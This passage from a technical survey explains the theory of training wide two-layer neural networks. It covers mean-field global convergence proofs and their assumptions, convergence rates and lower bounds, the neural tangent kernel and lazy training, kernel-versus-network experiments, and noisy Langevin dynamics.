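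Inside the cone, moving downhill also takes a neuron away from the origin, because Ψ along any ray equals a negative number times the squared distance from the origin. The neuron's outward speed is therefore proportional to its distance from the origin, so that distance grows exponentially. Late in training, the distribution is close to its assumed limit, so the same holds for the actual potential, with slightly weaker constants. If the cone contains any mass by then, the neurons' average squared distance from the origin goes to infinity, which contradicts convergence.

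The separation condition guarantees that the cone contains some mass. A neuron at the origin never moves, and other neurons slow down in proportion to their remaining distance as they approach it, so none can reach it in finite time. The flow can deform a ring of neurons around the origin but cannot break it or pull it across the origin, so at every finite time there are still neurons in every direction. The ring may collapse as t goes to infinity, but the proof uses the ring only at one late, finite time.

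For sigmoid neurons the output weight grows linearly instead of exponentially. The proof must also cover neurons whose inner parameters are in a favorable region but whose output weights have the wrong sign. Chizat and Bach show that some of these output weights pass through zero before the inner parameters leave that region.

*Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) gives a shorter proof for smooth 2-homogeneous neurons. It describes each neuron by its length r and its direction, and records only how much squared length r² lies in each direction. The resulting measure on the sphere moves downhill on Ψ, grows where Ψ is negative, and shrinks where Ψ is positive, so its total mass can change, unlike in the mean-field equation. If this measure starts with some mass in every region of the sphere and converges, its limit is a global minimum.

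### What the theorems take for granted

The largest assumption is that the flow converges. Gradient descent can fail to converge even on some smooth functions of a few variables. Chizat and Bach did not expect this when the trajectories stay in a bounded region, but they could not rule it out for networks. They weakened the assumption to require only that the distribution of directions, weighted by squared length, converges.

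The proof also requires a level −η at which the slope of Ψ is never zero. Sard's theorem guarantees that one exists if Ψ is differentiable enough times, and the known counterexamples are artificial. The condition is still hard to check for a given network, because Ψ is an average over the data.

ReLU causes a more serious problem, because its gradient jumps where w·x + b = 0. Chizat and Bach point out that the gradient flow is then undefined even for finitely many neurons. They therefore reparameterize the network, giving each neuron a fixed sign and replacing every weight θ with θ|θ|. Their ReLU theorem applies to this modified network, which can represent the same functions and has a continuous gradient but follows a different path in training.

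Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks in the Mean Field Regime*, treated ordinary ReLU neurons. A smooth data distribution helps because averaging over x smooths out the jumps in the ReLU's derivative. For training that starts with neurons in all directions, the paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the risk to reach its minimum. The condition concerns the convergence of the network's output, not of its parameters, and it also covers targets that no distribution of neurons represents exactly.

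The proof of the sigmoid theorem had a gap. It required the slope of Ψ at the edge of the good region to stay above a positive constant, even when that region extends to infinity. But a sigmoid saturates as its inner weights grow, so the slope can approach zero. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, repaired the proof by adding a condition on how fast the slopes can change far from the origin, and showed that the relevant examples satisfy it.

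Petit and colleagues also extended the theorem to activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are smooth and approach ReLU for large inputs. These functions are not exactly homogeneous, so a neuron in a good direction is not guaranteed to keep growing if it starts near the origin. The proof instead follows neurons whose inner and output weights are both large, where the function is nearly homogeneous. This version requires the inputs to have a density, so it does not directly apply to a finite training set. A second version allows finite data but requires the correlation between a neuron's activation and the remaining errors to have a well-defined peak somewhere in parameter space.

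The argument needs more care when the network has several outputs. The sign of a neuron's output weight determines which way its inner weights move in the single-output case, but with several outputs that weight is a vector, which can rotate during training and push the inner weights out of the good region. Petit and colleagues handle this rotation by following neurons whose inner weights stay near the best position for their current output direction.

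The same approach works for a single attention layer, the component of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. The layer's parallel heads take the place of neurons, and their number goes to infinity. Petit and colleagues also allow Gaussian initial weights, which the 2018 theorems excluded by requiring the initial distribution to be bounded, at least in the output weights. They still assume that the flow converges.

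### Small networks that fail and larger ones that succeed

Chizat and Bach tested how many neurons it takes for this behaviour to appear. In one experiment, they trained a network to reproduce the outputs of a 4-neuron ReLU network on Gaussian inputs. Although 4 neurons are enough to represent the target exactly, training failed with 5. It succeeded with 10 and with 100. Their theorem does not cover this experiment because they used ordinary ReLU neurons.

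The other test came from signal processing. The target was a set of five spikes on a circle, observed through a filter that removed the high frequencies and added noise. Each particle had a position and a weight, and all the weights started at zero. The particles did not reach a minimum when there were six of them, but they did when there were 10 or 100.

One could also reach a global minimum by covering the parameter space with a fixed grid of neurons and training only the output weights, which is a convex problem. However, the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the dimension. When Chizat and Bach let the neurons move, they needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest solution contains.

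Bach and Chizat repeated the test in 100 dimensions with ten target neurons. They trained each network for 10,000 steps of SGD on fresh batches of 100 examples, and counted a run as a success if the risk ended below 0.001. Over 30 repetitions at each width, the success rate rose quickly towards 1 as the width increased beyond ten. In a two-dimensional version with four target neurons, 20 neurons were enough. The theorem describes only the infinite-width limit, so it does not explain why so few neurons are enough, which Bach and Chizat list as an open question.

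These targets are favorable cases because a few neurons can represent each of them exactly. The experiments show that a small surplus of neurons can be enough for such targets, but they do not show what happens when no small network fits the target.

### The solution that logistic loss selects

For classification with labels y = ±1, a common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). If the network classifies every training example correctly, doubling its output lowers the loss on every example, so the loss never reaches its infimum of zero and the weights grow without bound. The flow does not converge, and the theorems above do not apply. We can still ask which function the output approaches after rescaling.

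A wide network can fit a finite training set with many different functions, some of which predict new data badly. Bach and Chizat review results that identify the function a ReLU network learns as both its width and the training time go to infinity.

If the hidden neurons stay fixed in random directions and training changes only the output weights, the rescaled output approaches the function that satisfies y f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example with the smallest sum of squared output weights. If training changes both layers and the rescaled output converges, the limit satisfies the same constraints with the smallest variation norm, which is the smallest total of absolute output weights needed to represent the function with unit-length hidden neurons. Each limit has the largest margin, meaning the largest minimum of y f(x) over the training examples, among functions with the same value of the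 corresponding norm.

Bach had compared the same two quantities in 2014 as penalties added to the loss. Here gradient descent produces the preference without a penalty. The two quantities differ greatly in high dimensions, because the norm for fixed hidden neurons is infinite for any function with fewer than about d/2 derivatives.

In an experiment with 1,000 hidden neurons, the first two coordinates of each input determined which of nine randomly labeled clusters it belonged to, and the remaining coordinates were noise. Training both layers produced boundaries made of straight segments, while training only the output layer produced smooth curves. Training both layers also gave a lower test error, both in 15 dimensions and with 256 examples as the dimension varied.

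The theorem assumes that the rescaled output converges and gives no rate, so it does not show how long training takes to find this function. It therefore does not provide an efficient convex algorithm for minimising the variation norm, and none is known.

### Rates of convergence

In their 2021 review, Bach and Chizat could not bound the time needed to reach a given risk, and their only bound on the number of neurons was exponential in the training time. *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and Yu, 2022) obtained exponential convergence, but for training with added noise.

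Without noise, convergence rates have required strong assumptions. Petit and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that the training loss of a wide network decays exponentially if the output weights are fixed and the training inputs are linearly independent. Linear independence limits the training set to at most d examples, where d is the input dimension.

Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, proved a rate for infinitely wide ReLU networks in which both layers learn. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the target is itself an infinitely wide network whose neurons cover every direction with a smooth positive density. The starting density must be smooth and positive too. If the initial risk is small enough, then

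R(t) ≤ R(0) · (1 + t/C)^−(1 + (2γ + 2)/d).

Here R(t) is the risk at time t, C is a constant, and γ is the number of derivatives the starting density has. The target density must have one more derivative, and γ must be at least d/2. For d = 2 and γ = 1, the risk falls at least as fast as t⁻³. Before this result, convergence had not been proved in this setting, even without a rate.

The decay is polynomial because fine detail takes longer to learn. Chizat and colleagues show this in a simpler model on a torus, with a uniform target. There the error splits into waves, each decaying exponentially at its own rate. With the smoothness that corresponds to ReLU, the rate is proportional to the frequency raised to the power −d. A wave of frequency 10 therefore decays 100 times more slowly than a wave of frequency 1 when d = 2, and ten billion times more slowly when d = 10. Convergence is fast only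 if the error starts with little fine detail, which is why the theorem requires so many derivatives.

Restated as a condition on the target function, the theorem's assumption is that the function has at least d + 2 derivatives, where d is the number of inputs. For MNIST digit images, which have 784 inputs, this would mean 786 derivatives. The theorem also covers only networks with non-negative output weights and functions with f(x) = f(−x), so the network can represent a general smooth function of this kind only after a large constant is added to the function.

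The requirement of a small initial risk may be hard to remove, because some finite ReLU networks have strict local minima where gradient descent gets stuck. However, in all their experiments with two-dimensional inputs and 800 neurons, Chizat and colleagues saw convergence to the target from starting points that the theorem does not cover, at rates slightly faster than the theoretical ones.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, ran similar tests at d = 128 with 32,768 neurons. Their four targets varied in smoothness but depended on only one input coordinate. The loss converged for all four, and the integral of its square root over time was larger for rougher targets. At d = 2, the loss for the roughest target fell so slowly that this integral had not levelled off by the end of training. Glasgow and Bruna need the integral to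 be finite to transfer convergence to networks of finite width. If the loss falls faster than t⁻², their guarantee needs a number of neurons only polynomial in d and in the inverse of the target loss, but they note that many practical tasks appear to converge more slowly than this.

### Targets that take too long

Some targets must take a long time to learn because the neurons can move only a limited distance in a given time. The risk falls at a rate equal to the neurons' mean squared speed and can fall by at most its initial value R(0), so by time t the neurons have moved a root-mean-square distance of at most √(t·R(0)). Chizat and Bach use the same bound when they derive the limit.

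For a ReLU network, the variation norm of the output is at most half the average squared length of the neurons. If the root-mean-square length starts at 1 and R(0) = 1, the norm at time t is therefore at most ½(1 + √t)², or about 60 at t = 100. For large t, this bound grows in proportion to t.

The functions with a finite variation norm form Barron space. A target outside this space has an infinite norm, so the network can approach it only if the network's own norm grows without limit. Training speed then depends on how well networks of norm t can approximate the target.

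Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, turned this into a lower bound on the risk. For some Lipschitz (bounded-slope) targets, the risk cannot fall faster than about t^(−4/(d−2)). At d = 10 this is t^(−1/2), so reducing the risk tenfold takes 100 times as long. At d = 100 it takes more than 10²⁴ times as long. In their experiments, training on general Lipschitz targets became slower as the dimension rose, while training on targets in Barron space took about the same time in every dimension.

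Smoother targets help only if the number of derivatives grows in proportion to the dimension. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (Na and Yang, 2025) extended the lower bound to targets with r continuous derivatives and to any Lipschitz activation function. For some of these targets, the risk cannot fall faster than about t^(−4r/(d−2r)). With d = 100 and r = 10, the exponent is −½, the same as for Lipschitz targets in ten dimensions. These are worst-case results, and a target that depends on only a few coordinates may be much easier to learn.

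A target in Barron space does not guarantee fast training either. Glasgow and Bruna cite *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks Using Gradient Descent* (2020), in which Goel and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian inputs, gradient descent on the squared error cannot learn every target network with one hidden layer in time polynomial in d. The result holds for a broad class of activation functions that includes ReLU and sigmoids.

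Their proof constructs a family of M small networks whose outputs are uncorrelated and each have mean square 1. For any fixed function of mean square 1, the squared correlations with the M networks add to at most 1, so they average at most 1/M. The gradient depends on the target only through such correlations. When M is huge, the part of the gradient that distinguishes one target from another is therefore tiny, and the error in estimating the gradient from a realistic number of examples hides it.

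This does not contradict Chizat and Bach's result. In their limit the gradients are exact and training can last as long as necessary, so even a very weak signal eventually makes the right neurons grow.

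## The kernel limit, in which neurons barely move

Dividing the sum over neurons by √N instead of N gives a different infinite-width limit, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) derived shortly after the first mean-field papers appeared. Convergence is much easier to prove in this limit, and the training loss falls exponentially fast in both two-layer and deep networks. However, the hidden neurons hardly change, so training amounts to regression on features already set by the random initial weights.

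### From a network to a fixed kernel

Leaving out the offset b, the network is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

and all its weights start as independent standard Gaussian numbers. As before, σ*(x; θ) = a σ(w·x) is the contribution of one neuron. Let the training loss be (1/2n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))², where the ½ only removes a factor of 2 later. Gradient flow then moves neuron i with velocity

dθᵢ/dt = (1/√N) · (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) ∇σ*(xⱼ; θᵢ).

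Everything after the factor 1/√N is of order one, so each weight moves a distance of order 1/√N in a fixed time. To see what such small movements do to the output, we expand f to first order in the parameters:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (1/√N) Σᵢ ∇σ*(x; θᵢ(0))·(θᵢ − θᵢ(0)),

where f₀ is the output at the start. The movement of each neuron is of order 1/√N, but all the neurons move to reduce the same errors, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. The sum has N terms of order 1/√N, and the factor in front brings the total to order one. The next terms in the expansion contain the square of the movement, which is of order 1/N, so they add up to only 1/√N. In a network with 10,000 neurons, the linear approximation is therefore off by only about 0.01.

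Combining the velocity with the expansion gives an equation for the output alone:

df(x)/dt = (1/n) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)), with K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇σ*(x; θᵢ)·∇σ*(x′; θᵢ).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much correcting an error at x′ also changes the output at x, as does the average in Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's equation for the output. Under the 1/√N scaling, however, the neurons move too little to change K. Its initial value also hardly depends on the random draw, because K is an average over many independent neurons. Jacot and colleagues proved both facts for any fixed training time as the width goes to infinity.

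For the two-layer network, taking the gradients gives

K(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)] + (x·x′) E[σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)],

where E averages over the Gaussian weights w. The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the inner weights. For ReLU neurons and two inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, the averages work out to

K = [sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ] / 2π.

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.64 at 45 degrees, 0.16 at 90 degrees and 0 for opposite inputs.

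Suppose the training set has two inputs at right angles. If the errors on the two examples are equal, correcting one slightly reduces the other, and both shrink at the rate (1 + 0.16)/2 = 0.58. If the errors are equal in size but have opposite signs, correcting one slightly increases the other, and the rate is (1 − 0.16)/2 = 0.42. With n examples, the errors split into n components, each of which decays exponentially at its own rate. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, since the slowest components tend to be the noisiest.

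At the end of training, the output is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σⱼ cⱼ K(x, xⱼ),

with the n coefficients cⱼ chosen so that the function fits every example. This procedure is called kernel regression. If the two labels in the example are 1 and 0 and f₀ is zero, the coefficients are 1.03 and −0.16, and the prediction for an input halfway between the two is 0.55. We can therefore find what an infinitely wide network would predict after training by solving n linear equations, without training any network.

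### Why convergence is easy to prove

The values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) form an n × n matrix. If its smallest eigenvalue λ is positive, the training loss at time t is at most e^(−2λt/n) times its initial value. Jacot and colleagues proved that λ is positive for distinct inputs on a sphere, provided that the activation function is not a polynomial and the neurons have offsets. Unlike Chizat and Bach's theorem for the mean-field limit, this result does not require assuming that the flow converges or following neurons into good regions, because the loss is convex in the outputs and a fixed kernel with λ > 0 always moves the outputs in a direction that lowers it.

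This argument does not depend on the number of layers. In a deep network, K(x, x′) multiplies the derivatives of the output at x and at x′ with respect to each parameter, and adds up the products. Jacot and colleagues compute its limit layer by layer. Adding a layer to a network with kernel K gives the new kernel

K_new = K · Σ̇ + Σ.

Σ is the covariance of the new layer's random outputs, which Williams had calculated for one hidden layer. Σ̇ is the corresponding average with σ′ in place of σ. The first term comes from training the earlier layers and the second from training the new layer. In the proof, the widths go to infinity one layer at a time.

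Other groups soon proved similar results for finite networks. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) recounts that gradient descent converges exponentially fast and stays close to the linearised network once the width exceeds a threshold that depends on n and d. A series of papers lowered this threshold within about a year.

Jacot and colleagues also tested how wide a network must be in practice for the limit to describe it. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers trained for 200 steps, the kernel visibly grew at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. In another experiment with only four training points, even networks of width 50 had final outputs distributed much as the limit predicts. On MNIST digits, narrower networks deviated more from the predicted path and seemed to learn faster than wide ones, perhaps because their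 kernels grew.

### Laziness comes from the output scale

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that neurons barely move in wide networks because of the scale of the output, not the number of neurons. The paper calls training lazy if the model behaves like its linearisation at initialisation throughout training.

Lazy training can occur even with a single parameter. Consider the model α(θ² − 1), which starts at θ = 1, where its output is 0, and is trained to output 1. If the output multiplier α is 1, θ must move to 1.41, and the slope of the model rises by 41% on the way. If α is 100, θ only has to move to 1.005, and the slope rises by only 0.5%, so the model stays almost linear in θ throughout training.

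For the squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy if

κ = (initial error) × (curvature of the model) / (slope of the model)²

is much smaller than 1. In the example κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100. Multiplying any model by α multiplies its curvature by α and its squared slope by α², so κ falls as 1/α if the initial error stays bounded. One way to ensure this is to start the neurons in pairs with equal inner weights and opposite output weights, which makes the initial output zero.

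Now suppose a two-layer network has a factor c in front of the sum over neurons. For random initial weights whose contributions average to zero, Chizat and colleagues show that κ is at most of order

1/√N + 1/(Nc).

With c = 1/√N, both terms vanish as N grows, so the network becomes lazy, whereas with c = 1/N the second term stays at 1. Because 1/√N equals √N · (1/N), the kernel limit is the same as a mean-field network with an output multiplier that grows as √N. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also treats laziness as a by-product of the parametrisation, and notes that other infinite-width limits can outperform the lazy one.

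Simon and colleagues illustrate the effect by training a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed width of 200 neurons, the "student", to reproduce the output of a three-neuron "teacher" on two-dimensional inputs. The student's output is α/200 times the sum over its neurons, so the 1/√N scaling would correspond to α = √200, or about 14. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow considerably and gather around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With α = 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move and do not reveal the teacher's directions. Simon and colleagues adapted this experiment from Chizat and colleagues, who had made a 20-neuron student lazy by increasing its initial weights.

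Chizat and colleagues trained students of increasing width to match a three-neuron teacher in 100 dimensions. With the factor 1/√N, the test error increased with width, while with 1/N it stayed close to zero.

The two limits compare as follows:

| | Mean-field limit | Kernel limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/N | 1/√N |
| Movement of each neuron | Order 1 | Order 1/√N |
| Equation | Nonlinear partial differential equation for the distribution of neurons | Linear differential equation for the outputs (with squared error) |
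| Convergence | To a global minimum if the flow converges and the neurons start spread out, usually without a rate | Exponential decay of the training loss if the kernel matrix has only positive eigenvalues |
| Feature learning | Yes | No, since the change in each activation vanishes |

Chizat and colleagues accepted that very wide deep networks with standard initial weights become lazy. They pointed out that, with more than two layers, independent random weights must be roughly this size to keep the gradients from exploding or vanishing at the start of training. But they claimed that the networks that perform well in practice are far from this limit. Researchers later found a scaling, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), that lets deep networks learn features at infinite width.

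### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, by Ghorbani and colleagues, shows how much a fixed kernel limits what a network can learn. When inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and there are fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) training examples, a kernel method can fit at most the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. This holds for every kernel that is unchanged by rotating the inputs, including the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth with Gaussian initial weights.

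This is because such a kernel has no preferred direction before training and, since it is fixed, does not gain one during training. A general polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has on the order of d^ℓ coefficients. Kernel regression has to determine all of them from the data, even if the target depends on only one coordinate. To learn anything about the target x₁³ − 3x₁ in 100 dimensions, it needs on the order of 100³, or a million, examples.

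Gradient descent on the network can do much better. Suppose the target is a single neuron, σ(w·x), with an unknown w. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that a network with one hidden neuron learns it from about d log d examples, or roughly 460 for d = 100, ignoring constants. The kernel method's error stays above a positive constant for any number of examples polynomial in d. This comparison favours the network, which has exactly the right number of neurons, and does not show that a wide network would learn the target as fast.

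*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compares a trained network with its linearisation at the same width. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is quadratic, the neurons square their inputs, and data are unlimited. Suppose the target is the sum of the squares of one tenth of the d input coordinates, minus its mean, and the network has d/10 neurons. When d is large, the trained network learns the relevant directions and its error goes to zero. The linearised network can fit the target only along the random directions in which its neurons started. The paper's formula gives it an error of 0.9² × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.82, relative to always predicting zero. If only the output weights are trained, at least 90% of the error remains, even with many more neurons than input dimensions.

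For quadratic targets, the gap between the trained and linearised networks disappears when N exceeds d, because the random directions then span the whole input space. But for polynomials of degree three or higher, the linearised network's error does not vanish for any fixed ratio of N to d.

These results seem to conflict with experiments in which kernels did almost as well as networks on real data. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* by dropping the assumption that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Suppose the target depends on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along these as along the others. The number of examples that a kernel needs then depends on the effective dimension

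d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

in place of d. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the effective dimension is 1,024 if the variance is equal in all directions, but only 16 if r² = 64. For a quadratic target, the required number of examples drops from the order of a million to a few hundred. The data themselves then point to the directions that matter, so the kernel does not have to find them.

Images have this property to some extent. Most of their variation lies in low frequencies, meaning broad patches of light and dark, and so does most of the information about what they show. To test the explanation, Ghorbani and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On the original pictures, a two-layer network with 4,096 neurons and the corresponding kernel had similar accuracy. When the researchers added noise to the high frequencies, which made the inputs vary more evenly, the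 kernel's accuracy fell much faster than the network's. They saw the same pattern when they replaced the low frequencies of CIFAR-10 photographs with noise and compared a convolutional network with its kernel. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image.)

### Kernels and networks on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, became the main test of whether the kernel limit explains the performance of deep networks. Chizat and colleagues widened the layers of two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 by a factor of eight and ResNet-18 by a factor of seven, and used an output multiplier of 10⁷ to force lazy training. VGG-11 reached 61.7% accuracy on test images, compared with 89.7% under ordinary training. ResNet-18 reached 56.7%, compared with 91.0%. Older methods with fixed features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

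Part of this gap comes from optimisation. The lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, although they had more than enough parameters to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning some components of the error decay far more slowly than others.

Computing the infinite-width kernel exactly and solving the regression directly avoids this problem. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to do this for convolutional ReLU networks. Their best kernel, for a network with 11 layers, reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was ten percentage points above the previous best result for a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, but well below the trained networks of Chizat and colleagues, which had different architectures.

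Kernels did better when data were scarce, because a network that learns features needs enough data to find them. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) compared convolutional kernels with ResNet-34 on random subsets of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the 14-layer kernel was 36.57% accurate and the network 33.15%. With 640 images, the gap narrowed to 42.63% against 41.66%, and with 1,280 the network could do better than the kernel.

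*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee et al., 2020) compared the two kinds of network across several architectures. Kernels often outperformed finite networks but usually performed worse than conventional convolutional networks, according to a summary in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025).

### In defence of the kernel limit

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the contrast between lazy training and feature learning is too simple. In the kernel limit, the change in each hidden activation goes to zero, but their experiments show that the total change across the last hidden layer does not. They also prove that this layer does not stay constant in the limit. Small changes can add up across a wide layer. If each of 10,000 activations changes by 0.01, the vector of all activations moves a distance of √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. Jacot and colleagues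 had already remarked that the changes are individually small but collectively significant.

Whether this counts as feature learning depends on the definition. A vector of 10,000 activations of order one has a length of about 100, so a movement of length 1 changes it by only 1%, and this percentage shrinks as the network widens. The kernel also stays fixed, so the lower bounds on the number of examples still hold.

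St-Arnaud and colleagues also respond to a second objection, about depth. As layers are added to an infinitely wide network, the kernel's predictions on new inputs eventually stop depending on the data. For ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, they prove that the predictions remain informative if depth and training time grow at suitable rates with the size of the dataset.

A fixed kernel can also have useful structure built into it. The lower bounds of Ghorbani and colleagues assume a kernel that treats all directions alike, but the kernel of a convolutional network does not treat them alike. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality if the target is local, meaning that it depends on small patches of the input. The kernel adapts to the size of these patches without the features changing.

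Linearisation may be most realistic for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2025 suggesting that language models remain nearly linear in their parameters during fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model rather than a random one, the tangent kernel already contains the features learned in pretraining. But Favero finds that linear fine-tuning does not explain "task arithmetic", in which researchers add or subtract the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs to combine or remove skills in large pretrained models.

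## Global convergence with noise, and its cost

Global convergence is easier to prove when training includes random noise. With noise and weight decay, the distribution of neurons in an infinitely wide network approaches the same limit from almost any starting distribution. The proof therefore does not need to assume that training converges, whereas Chizat and Bach's theorem does. However, the noise keeps the final risk above its minimum. Reducing the noise shrinks this gap, but the theorems' bound on training time can then grow exponentially.

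### A diffusion term

Mei and colleagues analysed both ordinary and noisy SGD in 2018. Noisy SGD adds weight decay and random noise to the usual update. The weight decay shrinks every parameter by a fraction 2λs at each step, where s is the step size and λ is now the strength of the decay. The noise is Gaussian and independent for each parameter, with mean zero and variance proportional to s/β. Physicists call β the inverse temperature, and a large β means little noise.

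A training time t contains about t/s steps, and the variances of independent random numbers add up. The injected noise therefore builds up a variance proportional to t/β, whatever the step size, and it survives as the steps become small. The mean-field equation gains a diffusion term:

∂ρₜ/∂t = 2 ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ_λ(θ; ρₜ)) + (2/β) Δρₜ, with Ψ_λ(θ; ρ) = Ψ(θ; ρ) + (λ/2)|θ|².

Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in all D directions. The diffusion term alone would make the neurons spread out forever, but weight decay adds a quadratic term to the potential that keeps them confined. This evolution is called mean-field Langevin dynamics, after the Langevin equation for a single particle that moves under a force and random kicks.

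### Free energy and its minimiser

Noisy training minimises a quantity called the free energy:

F(ρ) = ½ R(ρ) + (λ/2) ∫ |θ|² ρ(dθ) − (1/β) Ent(ρ), where Ent(ρ) = −∫ ρ(θ) log ρ(θ) dθ.

The entropy Ent(ρ) is high when the neurons are spread out. For a Gaussian with standard deviation τ in each of D directions, it equals D log τ plus a constant, so it falls to minus infinity as the neurons gather at a point.

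The free energy has only one minimiser because it is strictly convex in ρ. The risk is convex, the weight-decay term is linear, and the negative entropy is strictly convex, since a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the two have on average. If there were two minimisers, their equal mixture would have a lower free energy than either, which is impossible.

To find the minimiser, imagine moving a little mass from θ to θ′. Per unit of mass, the free energy changes by the difference between the values of Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρ at θ′ and at θ. At the minimum no such move can help, so this quantity must be the same everywhere. Solving for ρ gives

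ρ*(θ) = exp(−βΨ_λ(θ; ρ*)) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the total mass 1. The distribution ρ* appears on both sides because the potential depends on where all the neurons are. Weight decay is necessary here, because if V and U are bounded, Z would be infinite without it.

The earlier example, in which each neuron contributes θx and the target is y = x, can be solved by hand. If m is the mean of θ, then Ψ_λ = λθ²/2 − (1 − m)θ, so ρ* is a Gaussian with mean (1 − m)/λ and variance 1/(βλ). Its mean must equal m, which gives m = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1 and β = 100, the mean is 0.909, the variance is 0.1 and the risk is 0.008. With noise, every starting distribution leads to the same Gaussian, whereas without noise the final distribution kept the shape of the initial one.

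### Why training reaches the minimum

Since ρ∇log ρ = ∇ρ, the diffusion term is equivalent to an extra velocity that carries neurons from crowded regions to sparse ones. The total velocity is −2∇(Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρ), and the free energy changes at the rate

dF/dt = −2 ∫ |∇(Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρₜ)|² ρₜ(dθ).

The free energy stops falling only if Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρ is constant wherever there are neurons. Without noise, training could stall at a bad distribution that met a similar condition, because better positions could lie where there were no neurons. Mei and colleagues showed that noise makes ρₜ positive everywhere at any time after the start, so this sum must be constant over the whole parameter space, and only ρ* satisfies this.

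They proved that noisy training converges to ρ* from any starting distribution with finite free energy, provided that the neurons' contributions are bounded and V and U are smooth. They also proved that the risk of ρ* exceeds the lowest achievable sum of the risk and the weight-decay penalty by at most C·D/β, where C is a constant. The bound depends on the dimension D because of the entropy term, as concentrating the neurons within a distance τ of good positions raises the free energy by about (D/β) log(1/τ). For a fixed accuracy, β must therefore grow in proportion to D.

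For a finite network, Mei and colleagues showed that noisy SGD comes within any chosen distance of the optimum by a time T that does not depend on N, but their theorem gives no formula for T. A heuristic argument suggests that T may be exponential in D, and they note that examples can be constructed where it is exponential and others where it stays constant. The required width is of order D·e^(CT), for another constant C, so if T is exponential in D, the guarantee requires a number of neurons that is doubly exponential in D.

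In *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2019) extended the convergence theorem to general convex losses and other penalties on the weights. Their proof does not require the homogeneous neurons that Chizat and Bach's relies on, although their model replaces each output weight with a bounded function of it. The condition on the starting distribution is so mild that all neurons may start at the same point. Their main theorem gives no convergence rate, and they could show exponential convergence only when the neurons interact weakly, or when the noise or the penalty is strong.

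### The log-Sobolev inequality

A rate requires a lower bound on how fast the free energy falls, in terms of how far it still has to fall. For an ordinary function g with minimum value g_min, such a bound is

|∇g|² ≥ 2α(g − g_min), for some α > 0.

It excludes plateaus above the minimum, and under gradient flow it makes the excess g − g_min shrink at least as fast as e^(−2αt).

The log-Sobolev inequality is the corresponding condition for distributions. It compares two measures of how much a distribution ρ differs from a reference distribution ν. The relative entropy KL(ρ|ν) is the average of log(ρ/ν) over ρ, and the Fisher information I(ρ|ν) is the average squared slope of log(ρ/ν). The reference ν satisfies the inequality with constant α if

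KL(ρ|ν) ≤ I(ρ|ν) / (2α) for every ρ.

In other words, if ρ is far from ν, the ratio between them must vary noticeably in places where ρ has mass.

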